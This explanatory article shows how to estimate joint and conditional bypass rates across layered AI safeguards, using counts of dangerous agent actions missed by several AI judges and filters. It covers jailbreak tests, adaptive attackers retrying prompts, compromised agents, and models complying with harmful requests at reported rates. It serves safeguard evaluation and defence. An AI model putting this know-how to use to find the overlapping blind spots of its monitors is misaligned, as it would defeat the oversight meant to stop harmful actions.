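# Estimating conditional bypass rates between layers of an AI safeguard stack

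## Bypass rates, joint bypasses and conditional rates

A safeguard stack is a set of protections around one language model, any of which can stop a harmful request, reply or action. AI developers build stacks because every safeguard they know how to make lets some attacks through. This practice is called defence in depth, a term from older safety engineering. In *Second Key Update*, an instalment of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) give the usual case for it, which is that if one safeguard fails, the others may still succeed.

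The conditional bypass rate is the share of attacks bypassing one safeguard that also bypass another. How often attacks get past both depends on this rate, which can't be measured by testing each safeguard alone. If two safeguards each let through one attack in ten, together they may let through one in ten, one in a hundred, or none, and the separate tests would give the same results in all three cases.

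### What goes into a stack

An input filter checks the prompt before the model responds. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested a filter that scores short stretches of a prompt by how improbable their wording is under the language model itself, and blocks the prompt if the score passes a threshold. They set the threshold so that the filter blocked 1% of ordinary instructions. The score measures how unusual the text is, not whether it is harmful.

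To screen for harm, developers train a separate classifier model to sort text into acceptable and unacceptable under a written policy. The one in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack, which they call a guard model, has about 8 billion parameters and checks both the user's prompt and the reply.

Another layer is the model's own refusal. Developers train models to decline certain requests, but some models do so much more reliably than others. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports results for Astra, the first model the company has placed in its highest category of cybersecurity capability. In a set of jailbreak tests, which try to get forbidden hacking help from the model, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. These results imply bypass rates of 8.5% and 41% for this layer alone.

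An output check examines the model's reply. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from the AI developer Anthropic, describes a system with one classifier for the prompt and a second that screens the reply as the model generates it. The second classifier can catch a harmful reply to a prompt that looked innocent.

OpenAI's stack for Astra combines refusals and classifiers with what the company calls offline detection and threat disruption. The last two act after an attack, so they can hinder the attacker's next attempt but do not stop the current one. They therefore do not belong in a calculation of how many attacks the stack blocks.

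Some systems with several safeguards are not stacks in this sense either. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Anthropic design in which a classifier that uses little computation screens all traffic. It passes only the suspicious exchanges, roughly a tenth of the total in one version, to a more accurate classifier that uses more computation. The first classifier cannot refuse anything by itself, so a harmful exchange gets through if either classifier misses it, and the pair misses at least as much as the worse of the two. Anthropic's researchers accepted this to save computation, and they set the first classifier to flag the vast majority of the harmful examples in their internal test sets. In a stack, any layer can block an exchange, so an attack has to get past all of them, but each extra layer also adds a chance of blocking a harmless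 request.

### A bypass is not yet a successful attack

The per-layer bypass rate is the share of a set of attacks that gets past one safeguard tested alone. Attack success is the share that produces the harmful result against the whole system. It can differ greatly from the per-layer rate because it requires every safeguard to fail and the model to comply.

Alotaibi and Ahmed sent 100 plainly worded harmful requests to Vicuna-7B, a small open model with weak safety training, behind the input filter for odd-looking text. The filter blocked none of them, so its bypass rate was 100%. Attack success was only 7%, the same as with no safeguard installed, because the model usually produced nothing harmful. They then replaced the plain requests with prompts that an automated search had tuned against the system. The filter again blocked none, and attack success rose to 72%. Because the filter's bypass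 rate was the same in both runs, the filter did not cause the tenfold difference in attack success.

A high bypass rate for one layer is therefore weak evidence about the system. A low rate is more informative, because if a layer with a veto lets through 4% of a set of attacks, at most 4% of that set can succeed, however badly the other layers perform.

### One table of counts

Four numbers from a study of agents are enough to define the remaining terms. Agents are language models with access to tools, which let them run commands, change files or delete a database. Some deployments put gates between the agent and its tools, and each gate decides whether to allow a proposed action before it runs. One common gate is an AI judge, a language model that makes this decision based on the action's text.

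Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, gave several such gates the same 560 actions, all labelled "block". Two of the judges were Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Claude Opus. A miss means that the judge let the action go ahead; sending it to a human reviewer counts as a catch. Yang treats the agent as already compromised, so the model can't be relied on to refuse, and an action that every gate misses would run. Haiku and Opus each missed 59 actions, including 29 that both missed.

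| | Opus missed | Opus caught | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Haiku missed** | 29 | 30 | 59 |
| **Haiku caught** | 30 | 471 | 501 |
| **Total** | 59 | 501 | 560 |

Each judge missed 59 of the 560 actions (shown in the table's margins), a per-layer bypass rate of 10.5%. The top left cell shows that 29 of the 560 actions got past both judges, so the joint bypass rate is 5.2%. Of the 59 actions that Haiku missed, Opus also missed 29, so Opus's conditional bypass rate is 49%.

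So an action that has already got past Haiku has a 49% chance of getting past Opus, although Opus misses only one dangerous action in ten overall. In the row below, Opus missed 30 of the 501 actions that Haiku caught, or 6%.

If the two judges missed actions independently, Opus's overall miss rate of 10.5% would also apply to the 59 actions that Haiku missed, and Opus would miss about 6 of them. Yang counted 29, nearly five times as many.

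One rule connects the three rates:

joint rate = rate of the first layer × conditional rate of the second, given a bypass of the first

With the counts above, 10.5% × 49% gives 5.2%. The rule holds for any two layers and any set of attacks because it only restates the counts: 59/560 × 29/59 = 29/560. Someone who has only the second layer's per-layer rate may use it in place of the conditional rate, but this assumes that bypassing the first layer doesn't change the chance of bypassing the second. Here it gives 10.5% × 10.5%, or 1.1%, which understates the joint bypass rate by a factor of almost five.

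The rule also shows what the second layer is worth. Haiku alone lets 59 of the dangerous actions through. Adding Opus stops 30 of those and leaves 29, so it halves the leak. Under independence it would have cut the leak by about nine tenths. As Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, correlated failure shrinks the gain from a second layer without removing it, and a second layer is worth something as long as it blocks anything that the first lets in. (They write the association between two layers as a correlation, phi, which is another way of summarising the same table.)

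Each additional layer adds a factor to the joint bypass rate. The third factor is the rate at which the third layer misses attacks that got past the first two. Yang's panel included a third Claude judge, Sonnet, which on its own missed 95 of the 560 actions, a per-layer rate of 17%. Of the 29 actions that escaped both Haiku and Opus, Sonnet missed 26, a conditional rate of about 90%, so adding it caught only three more. Multiplying the three per-layer rates would have predicted about one action escaping all three judges, instead of 26.

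### What the per-layer rates can and cannot settle

Suppose a developer has only the margins of the table, 59 misses for each judge. The joint count could be anything from 0, if the judges never miss the same action, to 59, if they miss exactly the same ones. In general, the joint rate cannot exceed the smaller of the two per-layer rates, because an action that both layers miss is among the misses of each. The 6 joint misses predicted under independence are near the bottom of the range, and the actual count of 29 is about halfway up.

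Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how widely the joint rate can vary for the same per-layer rates when there are many layers. They take ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If each technique fails exactly when the others do, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them add no protection. The joint rate can also be lower than under independence, and it would be zero if two of the ten never failed on the same input.

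The joint bypass rate is at least the sum of the two per-layer rates minus one, or zero if that is negative. The lower limit is therefore above zero when the two rates sum to more than one. Another collection in Yang's study contains 558 risky commands. A layer of written rules missed 431 of them under the stricter scoring, and the most accurate judge missed 336. These misses total 767, which is 209 more than the number of commands, so at least 209 commands must have escaped both layers.

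Conditional rates give an exact joint rate where these limits give only a range. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) works through the example of a caregiver robot that is safe only if three layers all hold at the same time. (In a safeguard stack, one layer holding is enough, but the arithmetic is the same.) Individually, the layers hold with probability 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. Those figures alone show only that all three hold at least 77% of the time, and multiplying them as if they were independent gives 78.7%. The paper also gives conditional probabilities of 0.94 for the second layer given that the first holds, and 0.96 for the third given that the first two hold. Multiplying these by the first layer's 0.95 gives 85.7%, which is exact if the inputs are right and doesn't require independence. Assuming independence therefore underestimated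 the joint rate in this example, although it was too optimistic for the two judges.

### The direction of conditioning

Because Haiku and Opus miss the same number of actions, their conditional bypass rates are the same in both directions. The rates differ when one safeguard misses more than the other. If 40 of 100 attacks get past a filter, 10 get past a classifier and 8 get past both, the classifier's bypass rate among attacks that get past the filter is 8 of 40, or 20%. The filter's bypass rate among attacks that get past the classifier is 8 of 10, or 80%. Someone could use the same eight attacks to argue that the safeguards complement each other, by quoting the 20%, or that one of them is redundant, by quoting the 80%.

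The joint rate is 8% in either direction (40% × 20% or 10% × 80%). In both directions, the conditional rate is also twice the layer's own rate (20% against 10% for the classifier, 80% against 40% for the filter), because the eight joint bypasses are twice the four expected if the layers were independent. The maximum conditional rate does depend on the direction. The classifier lets only 10 attacks past in total, so its conditional rate among the filter's 40 bypasses cannot exceed 25%, and its 20% is close to the worst possible even though it may look reassuring.

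The same thing happens in Yang's data. Opus missed 59 actions, Sonnet missed 95, and both missed 49. Sonnet missed 83% of the actions that Opus missed. Opus missed 52% of the actions that Sonnet missed, and the most it could have missed, given its 59 total misses, was 62%. A conditional rate is hard to interpret and easy to misuse unless it is reported with its direction and the per-layer rates.

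A developer deciding whether to add a safeguard to an existing stack needs the new layer's bypass rate on the attacks that already get through the stack. This conditional rate is the fraction of those attacks that would still succeed with the new layer in place. It may be much higher than the layer's bypass rate on attacks in general.

There are three views about which number to use for a whole stack. The first is to multiply the per-layer rates because, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains, if the layers fail independently, the probability that an attack succeeds is the product of their miss rates. The second is to measure the joint rate by running the same attacks against every layer and counting those that bypass all of them, as in the table of the two judges. The third, which Alotaibi and Ahmed argue for, is to measure attack success against the assembled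 stack, because neither of the other figures predicts what an attacker achieves against all the layers running together.

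## The case for multiplying per-layer failure rates

The case for multiplying starts from the differences in how safeguards work. A rule layer matches fixed patterns in a proposed action, a guard model judges meaning, and the filter for odd-looking text scores only the wording. An attacker who rewrites a prompt in fluent English gets past the filter but does not hide the prompt's purpose from the guard model. Alotaibi and Ahmed grant this point, although they argue against multiplying. Layers with unrelated blind spots should fail independently, in which case the stack's bypass rate is the product of the per-layer failure rates.

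Multiplying per-layer failure rates is sometimes accurate. Yang tested a layer of 174 written rules, which missed 13.4% of the 560 dangerous actions, and an AI judge, which missed 10.5%. Multiplying these rates predicts that both layers would miss 1.4% of the actions, and both missed 1.3% (7 actions). However, nobody was adapting the actions to get past the layers, and for two judges the same calculation was wrong by a factor of almost five.

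Per-layer tests also take little work. A company that sells an input filter can measure the filter's bypass rate without access to the model it will protect or to the other layers. When a developer replaces one layer, the rates for the others remain valid. Results from attacks on assembled stacks are much less reusable. Seven safeguards can form 120 different stacks of two or more, and each would need its own round of attacks.

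Multiplying per-layer rates can also estimate failure rates that are too low to test directly. By this method, three layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 0.1%. A tester needs 100 attacks to see about ten bypasses of one layer, but 10,000 to see about ten bypasses of all three. Multiplication saves even more testing in software engineering, where the required failure rates are lower. *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* (Salako and Strigini, 2013) gives the example of a safety system made of three programs, any one of which can prevent an accident. If each program fails at most once in 100 demands and the failures are independent, the system fails at most once in a million. Testers can afford to demonstrate the one-in-100 rate, but demonstrating very high reliability directly is expensive and adds little confidence.

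Finally, multiplying failure rates puts a value on each layer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". If layers fail independently, one that misses 10% of attacks cuts the number getting through to a tenth. This prediction is specific enough to test and correct.

A careful proponent would multiply only the failure rates of separate components. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) compares a language model to a donut whose hole represents its jailbreaks and random errors. In this comparison, adding safety instructions to the prompt or training the model to resist attacks puts sprinkles on the donut, so the developer still has only one layer.

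### Redundant hardware and N-version programming

Multiplying failure rates makes most sense for hardware that wears out. Two pumps break at different times, so the failure of one gives little reason to expect the other to fail the same day. But as Salako and Strigini explain, identical copies of a design contain identical design faults, so whatever makes one copy fail tends to make the others fail too.

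Engineers responded by making the redundant parts different from each other. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, gives the example of nuclear plants, which rely on concrete containment, shutdown rods and boronated water. These work on different physical principles, so a design mistake in the rods does not crack the concrete.

N-version programming applies this idea to software. Several teams write the same program from the same requirements without consulting each other, and the system compares their outputs, often by majority vote. Algirdas Avizienis and L. Chen proposed it in 1977. According to Bishop, developers of railway interlocking, Airbus flight controls and reactor protection systems have since used diverse software.

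In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson quote Avizienis as writing that developers could combine versions of a program that had not gone through the usual verification and validation into highly reliable software, perhaps at lower cost. He based this on what he called a "fundamental conjecture" that if the teams work independently, leftover faults are unlikely to cause similar errors at the same point in two or more versions. Elsewhere he wrote that the versions were unlikely to contain the same errors, so errors in their results would be uncorrelated.

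Although Knight and Leveson were Avizienis's opponents in a long dispute, they were right to object that he never gave a number for "low probability" or "not likely", so no experiment could show that he was wrong. They therefore tested statistical independence, which has an exact definition and which some practitioners were assuming. They used 27 versions of one program and rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

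Bishop separates two easily confused assumptions. The first is that separate teams will make different mistakes, which reduces coincident failures by some unstated amount. The second, which he calls much stronger, is that the probability of two programs failing together equals the product of their individual failure probabilities. Avizienis had evidence for the first assumption from one of his group's studies, in which only one identical pair turned up among 82 faults removed before acceptance testing. As Knight and Leveson replied, two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults doesn't show how often the programs fail together.

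The same gap exists for AI safeguards. A filter and a guard model work by different mechanisms, so they plausibly have different weaknesses, but we can't infer from this how often both fail.

According to Salako and Strigini, Littlewood and Miller showed in 1989 that versions developed by different processes could fail together less often than independence predicts. If layers are deliberately made diverse, multiplying their failure rates could therefore overestimate how often they fail together. Whether it does for a given pair would have to be tested.

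### The argument in AI safety

The software argument reappears almost word for word in the AI literature. Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, advise developers to stack several guardrails and combine them with defences inside the model, arguing that the mistakes of different defences are "likely to be uncorrelated". They give no data, and a claim hedged with "likely" is as hard to test now as it was in the 1980s.

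Patil (2026) makes the case more explicitly in *CivicShield*, a proposal for protecting government chatbots with seven layers. Patil writes that the probability of an attack getting through every layer is the product of the layers' individual failure probabilities, so an attack's chance of success falls exponentially as layers are added. In the paper's theoretical analysis, layering reduces successful attacks by one to two orders of magnitude compared with a single layer, even after allowing for correlated failures.

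Patil also simulated four of the seven layers, which together caught 72.9% of the adversarial scenarios and missed about 27%. A single layer can miss at most 100%, so these four cut the miss rate by at most a factor of about 3.7. The remaining three layers might supply the rest of the predicted reduction, but the simulation did not include them.

Dung and Mai cite documents in which OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles and Google DeepMind invokes it against misuse. But a company can endorse defence in depth without multiplying its layers' failure rates, and the rates it publishes may not be enough for others to do the calculation.

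### What developers report about each layer

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) contains answer rates, the share of harmful requests that the model answered when it should have refused. The rate was 0% for plain requests and at most 1% when the testers added jailbreaks. On a set of malicious tasks for agents it was 14%, without any jailbreak. xAI also describes filters that reject requests about biological and chemical weapons, among other subjects, but it reports no detection rate for them. Nor does it state whether the filters were running during the refusal tests, so the 1% could be a rate for the model alone or for the model and filters together.

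In the jailbreak section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI explains that it attacked the model without its production safeguards, and that the results therefore measure only one layer of its stack. It adds that classifiers and other safeguards make it "much more difficult" to obtain harmful help in production. The section doesn't quantify this effect, so readers cannot multiply the layers' failure rates. It also gives no attack success rate for the whole system to compare with such a product.

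*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, an undated opinion post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares what AI companies have disclosed about their safeguards against misuse. Its author says OpenAI and especially Anthropic gave a reasonable outline of a classifier-based plan and decent evidence that their safeguards are robust, but not a full safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use). The author found almost no information about safeguards in Google DeepMind's report and considers xAI's claims dubious.

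### Independence on the attacks that arrive

Even with a failure rate for every layer, the product is correct only if the layers fail independently on the attacks that the deployed system receives. Both the per-layer rates and whether the layers fail independently depend on the probabilities with which different inputs reach the system, which Salako and Strigini call the demand profile.

Suppose a filter misses 90% of fluent attacks and 10% of garbled ones, while a classifier does the reverse. Suppose also that the two fail independently within each kind of attack, so 9% of either kind gets past both. If half the attacks are fluent and half are garbled, each layer has an overall bypass rate of 50%. Multiplying these rates gives 25%, but only 9% of attacks get past both layers. If all the attacks are fluent, the rates are 90% and 10%, and their product is the correct 9%. The product's accuracy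 therefore depends on the mix of attacks, even when the safeguards stay the same. If some attacks were hard for both layers to catch and others were easy for both, the product would be too low.

Per-layer rates can also vary widely with the test data. Yang's rule layer missed 6.1% of dangerous actions in a collection its developers had used to patch missing rules, but 52.9% in an outside collection covering subjects the default rules did not target. Patil's simulated layers detected 70% of attacks in scenarios written for the study to resemble a public benchmark, but 47% on the benchmark itself. Multiplying compounds such errors. If three layers each miss 20% instead of the 10% measured in testing, the product rises from 0.1% to 0.8%.

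The demands on a reactor protection system come from the plant, not from an adversary. People who attack a language model drop the prompts that fail and send more of those that work, so the mix of attacks shifts towards prompts that get through. They can also try many times. At a success rate of 0.1% per attempt, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI accounts for this in its tests with adaptive attackers by counting the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a given number of attempts.

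### What a second layer adds

Adding a layer can be justified without assuming independence, because even a layer whose failures overlap with the first one's helps if it stops anything that the first lets through. The rule for joint rates gives the size of the benefit:

gain from the second layer = rate of the first layer × (1 − conditional rate of the second)

In Yang's data, adding Opus to Haiku lowers the bypass rate by 5.4 percentage points. Adding the rule layer to a judge with the same 10.5% bypass rate as Haiku lowers it by 9.3 points, even though the rules alone miss more actions than Opus does. The drop is larger because the rules stop 52 of the 59 actions the judge misses.

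Lowering one layer's miss rate may not lower the stack's. Yang added a pack of rules for cloud services to the rule layer, which cut its miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% under the stricter scoring. If rates multiplied, the whole stack's miss rate would also have fallen by 20%. But when Yang placed the enlarged rule layer behind every possible panel of three judges, it stopped exactly the same leaked actions as the original layer. In every panel, at least one judge had already caught each additional action that the enlarged layer caught.

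The weaker claim also held in the experiment that refuted independence. Knight and Leveson's programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and groups of three failed on 0.004%, about 17 times less often. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports a similar kind of gain for language models. Models trained on data filtered to remove dangerous material resisted two kinds of attack better when they also received circuit-breaking, which trains a model to disrupt its internal processing when it starts on something harmful.

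Much of the advice to stack defences depends only on this weaker claim, but quantifying a stack's failure rate also requires the conditional rate.

### Counting the model's refusal more than once

A separate mistake would make the product wrong even if every layer were independent. Testers often place one safeguard around a model and report the attack success rate. That rate already includes the effect of the model's own refusals, so multiplying several such rates counts the refusals once for each safeguard.

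Suppose a model complies with half of a set of attacks, and each of two filters lets 20% through. Testing each filter separately with the model gives an attack success rate of 10%, and multiplying the two rates gives 1%. If the layers fail independently, the correct figure is 50% × 20% × 20%, or 2%. With a third identical filter, the mistaken product is 0.1% and the correct one is 0.4%. The mistaken product counts the model's compliance rate once for each filter instead of only once.

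The effect is clearest with safeguards that do nothing. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests on Vicuna-7B, one automated attack succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguard, and five of the seven safeguards left that rate about the same. Multiplying five rates of 74% together gives 22%, so five layers that made no measurable difference individually would appear to stop more than two thirds of the successful attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed do not make this calculation, but anyone who multiplied attack success rates from separate evaluations would be making the same one.

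Attack success rates and bypass rates are easy to confuse because authors sometimes list them together. Patil's table of published defences has a column for attack success under adaptive attack, which lists 4.4% for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and up to 100% for six popular guardrail products. But Patil's text describes the second figure as the rate at which attackers evaded the guardrails, which is a bypass rate.

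To avoid the error, a developer can record whether each safeguard blocked each attack, regardless of how the model would have replied, and then treat the model's refusal as a separate layer with its own rate. Published rates also need checking before they are multiplied. If xAI's filters were running during its refusal tests, its 1% already includes their effect, and multiplying it by the filters' bypass rate would count the filters twice.

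## The case for measuring overlap on the same attacks

A tester can determine whether two safeguards fail independently on a given set of attacks by counting failures. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, came to the same view about redundant software after reviewing mathematical models of how programs fail together. They write that engineers can't assume two programs that each fail once in a thousand demands will fail together only once in a million, and have to measure the pair.

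For safeguards, that measurement is a plain count, which doesn't depend on any theory of why the failures coincide.

### One grid of verdicts

The tester chooses a fixed set of attacks, and every safeguard judges every attack, including those another safeguard has already blocked. The tester records the verdicts in a grid with one row per attack and one column per safeguard. In Yang's study of agent actions, the grid had 560 rows and five columns, one for the rule layer and one for each of four AI judges.

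In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson recorded a software experiment in this form, noting which of their 27 programs gave a wrong answer on each of a million test cases. As Littlewood and colleagues explain, this let them calculate how each of the 2,925 possible groups of three would have performed in a majority vote. The groups were more reliable on average than the single programs, but some groups were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs. A tester who had run only a few groups might have missed this.

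A grid also weakens the argument that multiplying bypass rates saves testing. A single grid with a column for each of seven safeguards gives the joint count for all 120 possible stacks of two or more, as long as a safeguard's verdict doesn't depend on which others are running.

Every layer has to be tested on the same text. Yang's 560 actions came with human-written descriptions, and 126 of them contained a word that revealed the danger. Yang hid the descriptions from the judges, but the rule layer had received them. Rerunning the rules without the descriptions changed 2 of the 560 verdicts, so the mismatch had little effect in this case.

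Counting rows treats every attack as equally common. A tester who knows how often each attack arrives can weight the rows instead, as in the formula that Littlewood and colleagues give for two programs:

joint rate = sum, over the attacks that both safeguards miss, of each attack's share of the traffic

### Why production logs are not enough

A developer usually can't measure the overlap from a deployed stack's logs, because the stack normally stops at the first block and the later layers never process what the earlier ones blocked.

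Suppose Haiku runs first and Opus judges only what Haiku allows. On Yang's 560 actions, the log would contain 501 blocks by Haiku, 30 by Opus and 29 actions that ran. These counts are enough to calculate the joint bypass rate and Opus's conditional bypass rate of 49%, but they don't show how Opus would have judged the 501 actions Haiku blocked.

Opus missed 30 of those 501 actions. If it had missed 246, its miss rate would have been 49% whether or not Haiku caught the action, so the two judges would have been independent. The log would have been the same in both cases. A developer who wanted to remove Haiku would need to know which case was true, because Opus alone would let through 59 actions in the first and 275 in the second.

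Traffic in real logs is also unlabelled. The 29 dangerous actions that ran would be mixed in with all the harmless ones that ran, so the developer couldn't count them. Having later layers judge blocked traffic too, without acting on their verdicts, would fill in the missing columns, but it would use up the computation that developers save by starting with layers that need little of it.

### Measures of overlap between two safeguards

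Several statistics summarise the overlap in a two-by-two table, and they can differ on which of two pairs overlaps more, as they do in Yang's data. Haiku and Opus each missed 59 actions, including 29 that both missed. A fourth judge, which Yang's records identify as GPT-5.5, missed only 8, and Haiku also missed 6 of those. GPT-5.5's count is low partly because it sent 47 dangerous actions to a human reviewer, which counts as a catch.

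| | If independent | Haiku and Opus | Haiku and GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Observed ÷ predicted joint misses** | 1 | 4.7 | 7.1 |
| **Odds ratio** | 1 | 15.2 | 28.2 |
| **Phi** | 0 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| **Highest phi these miss rates allow** | | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| **Beta factor** | 0 | 0.46 | not defined |
| **Multiplication-equivalent layers** | 2 | 1.32 | 1.40 |
| **Lowest layer count these miss rates allow** | | 1.00 | 1.31 |

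Judging by the first two rows, Haiku overlaps more with GPT-5.5. Judging by phi and the layer count, it overlaps more with Opus.

The simplest measure is the ratio of observed to predicted joint bypasses:

ratio = joint rate ÷ (p1 × p2)

Haiku and Opus had 29 joint misses, 4.7 times the 6.2 that independence predicts. This ratio is easy to explain, but it can't exceed one divided by the larger of the two layers' bypass rates. The rule layer missed 431 of Yang's 558 risky commands, so even if it had missed every command that a judge missed, the ratio would have been only 1.3. A ratio near 1 can therefore come from independent layers or from a layer that lets almost everything through.

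The odds ratio has no such ceiling. Among the actions that Haiku missed, Opus missed 29 and caught 30. Among those that Haiku caught, Opus missed 30 and caught 471. Dividing the first odds by the second gives:

odds ratio = (29 × 471) ÷ (30 × 30) = 15.2

The odds ratio of 15 is the same if Haiku and Opus swap places. Opus missed 49% of the actions that Haiku missed and 6% of those that Haiku caught, so a miss by Haiku makes a miss by Opus about eight times as likely, not 15 times. An empty cell in the table makes the odds ratio zero or infinite, however few attacks the table covers. In one of Yang's collections, none of the 129 dangerous actions escaped both the rules and a judge, so every odds ratio between the rules and a judge there is zero.

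Phi, the correlation between the two bypass outcomes, is the measure that links directly to the joint rate:

joint rate = p1·p2 + phi·√(p1(1−p1)p2(1−p2))

The first term is the product that independence predicts, and the second is the correction for overlap. For Haiku and Opus, the product is 1.1% and the correction is 0.43 × 9.4%, or 4.1%. They add up to the observed 5.2%. Littlewood and colleagues give the same equation for two programs but write the correction as a covariance. The equation is an identity, like the rule for conditional rates, so it holds for any table. When the two rates are equal, phi also equals the difference between the two conditional rates, here 49% minus 6%.

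A small phi can matter a great deal when the safeguards each miss few attacks. Suppose two layers each miss 1% of attacks. If they are independent, 0.01% of attacks get past both. If phi is 0.1, the figure is 0.109%, about eleven times as high.

Unequal miss rates cap phi. If p1 is the smaller rate, the highest possible value is:

highest phi = √(p1(1−p2) ÷ (p2(1−p1)))

GPT-5.5 missed 8 actions and Haiku missed 59. Even if Haiku had missed all 8, most of its misses would have been actions that GPT-5.5 caught, so phi could not have exceeded 0.35. The observed phi of 0.25 is 72% of that limit, while the phi for Haiku and Opus is 43% of its limit. For this reason, Alotaibi and Ahmed warn against comparing phi across pairs with different miss rates.

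Phi also changes with the attacks, and can even change sign. For the same two judges, it was 0.60, 0.38 and 0.49 across Yang's three collections. In the earlier example of a filter that misses mostly fluent attacks and a classifier that misses mostly garbled ones, phi is −0.64 on an even mix of the two kinds and zero on fluent attacks alone.

Reliability engineers use a different measure, the beta factor, for components that can fail from a shared cause, as when one flood stops every pump. Nuclear engineers led this work, and according to Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, their first guideline was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Beta is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause affecting all the components. If each of two components fails at rate p, then:

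joint rate = beta·p + ((1−beta)·p)²

For Haiku and Opus, this gives a beta of about 0.46. In this model, about 27 of each judge's 59 misses have a shared cause and the other 32 are independent. Two independent sets of 32 misses among 560 actions should overlap on about two actions by chance, which brings the joint count to 29.

*Common Cause Failure Models*, part of the documentation for PTC's reliability software, describes a basic version of the model that neglects those chance coincidences. Beta then equals the conditional bypass rate, 29/59, or 0.49. This version includes only single failures and failures of the whole group, so it leaves out the 43 actions in Yang's data that escaped exactly two of the three Claude judges. Another 26 escaped all three.

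The basic beta factor also assumes that components fail at equal rates, which is why the table has no value for Haiku and GPT-5.5. It cannot describe safeguards that fail together less often than chance predicts, as machines sometimes do. Rausand's *Risk Assessment* gives the example of two items that heat or shake each other, so that when one is down for repair, the other runs in better conditions and is less likely to fail. Beta therefore has no value for Yang's rule layer and Sonnet. Ten actions got past both, where independence predicts about 13, though that shortfall is small enough to be chance.

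Yang introduced the last measure in the table, the number of multiplication-equivalent layers. It is the number of independent layers, each missing at the stack's average rate, that would let through as much as the real stack does:

equivalent layers = ln(joint rate) ÷ ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and g is the geometric mean of the per-layer rates. For Haiku and Opus, g is 10.5%, and 10.5% raised to the power 1.32 is 5.2%. The two judges are therefore equivalent to 1.32 independent judges. All three Claude judges together are equivalent to 1.47.

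Two layers that overlap completely can still count as more than one. A pair's lowest possible count, which Yang calls the floor, is ln(smaller rate) ÷ ln(g), and it rises as the two rates move apart. One layer Yang tested, a list of 50 forbidden patterns, missed 86% of the dangerous actions. Paired with the judges, it gave counts of 1.91 to 1.97, which make the layers look almost independent. But total overlap would have given counts of 1.83 to 1.88, the floors for those pairs.

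Yang therefore also reports each count's position on a scale from its floor (0, total overlap) to the number of layers (1, independence). Haiku and Opus are at 0.32, and Haiku and GPT-5.5 are at 0.13. After this correction and the one for phi's ceiling, Haiku overlaps more with GPT-5.5 than with Opus on every measure.

A developer might still prefer that pair, since it lets through 1.1% of the dangerous actions, compared with 5.2% for Haiku with Opus. GPT-5.5's low miss rate more than makes up for the overlap. The layer count leaves out accuracy by design, so two independent layers that each miss 90% of attacks would score a perfect 2 while letting 81% through. Every measure here discards some information, so publishing the four counts is most useful, because readers can calculate any of the measures from them.

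### Three or more layers

The rule for joint rates extends to any number of layers, as a chain of conditional rates:

joint rate = p1 × (rate of layer 2 given a bypass of layer 1) × (rate of layer 3 given a bypass of layers 1 and 2) × …

Yang's counts give the whole chain for five layers:

| Layer added | Actions that got past every layer so far | Conditional bypass rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Haiku** | 59 of 560 | 10.5% |
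| **Opus** | 29 of 59 | 49% |
| **Sonnet** | 26 of 29 | 90% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 5 of 26 | 19% |
| **Rules** | 2 of 5 | 40% |

Multiplying the rates in the last column gives a joint rate of 2 in 560, or 0.36%. Multiplying the five per-layer rates instead gives an expected 0.002 actions in 560, about a thousand times fewer. Two actions are too few to estimate the joint rate precisely, but even one would be very unlikely if the layers were independent.

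The order of the layers changes the conditional rates but not their product. In the table, Sonnet comes third and seems to add almost nothing. If Sonnet and Opus go first, 49 actions get past both, and Haiku, now third, stops 23 of them. In either order, 26 actions get past all three judges. A conditional rate therefore measures what a layer adds to the specific layers before it, so a developer can't use it as a general score for that layer.

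Engineers have extended the beta factor in a similar way. PTC's *Multiple Greek Letter Model* uses several parameters, each giving the conditional probability that the cause of one component's failure also affects at least a given number of others. The model can therefore represent partial overlaps, which the basic beta model leaves out.

Pairwise measurements don't determine how often attacks get past three layers together. Suppose three layers each let through half of all attacks, and a quarter get past any given pair. Each pair is then independent, with a phi of zero. But the share that gets past all three could be anywhere from zero, if the third layer stops everything that gets past the other two, to a quarter, if it stops none of it. Multiplying the three individual rates gives an eighth.

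For Yang's three Claude judges, the pair counts give a narrower range, but they still don't determine how many actions all three missed. Opus missed 59 actions, of which Haiku also missed 29 and Sonnet also missed 49. Since 29 and 49 add up to 78, which is 19 more than 59, at least 19 actions must have been missed by all three. The number can't be higher than 29, because Haiku and Opus shared only 29 misses. The true number is 26, which can be found only from the full grid.

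### Seven safeguards on the same 800 prompts

Alotaibi and Ahmed made the most detailed measurement of this kind for language-model safeguards facing an attacker who adapts to them. They put seven safeguards around two open-weight models, Vicuna-7B and the more cautious Llama-2-7B. Using 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark, they ran the attacks in three replicates, each from a different random starting point.

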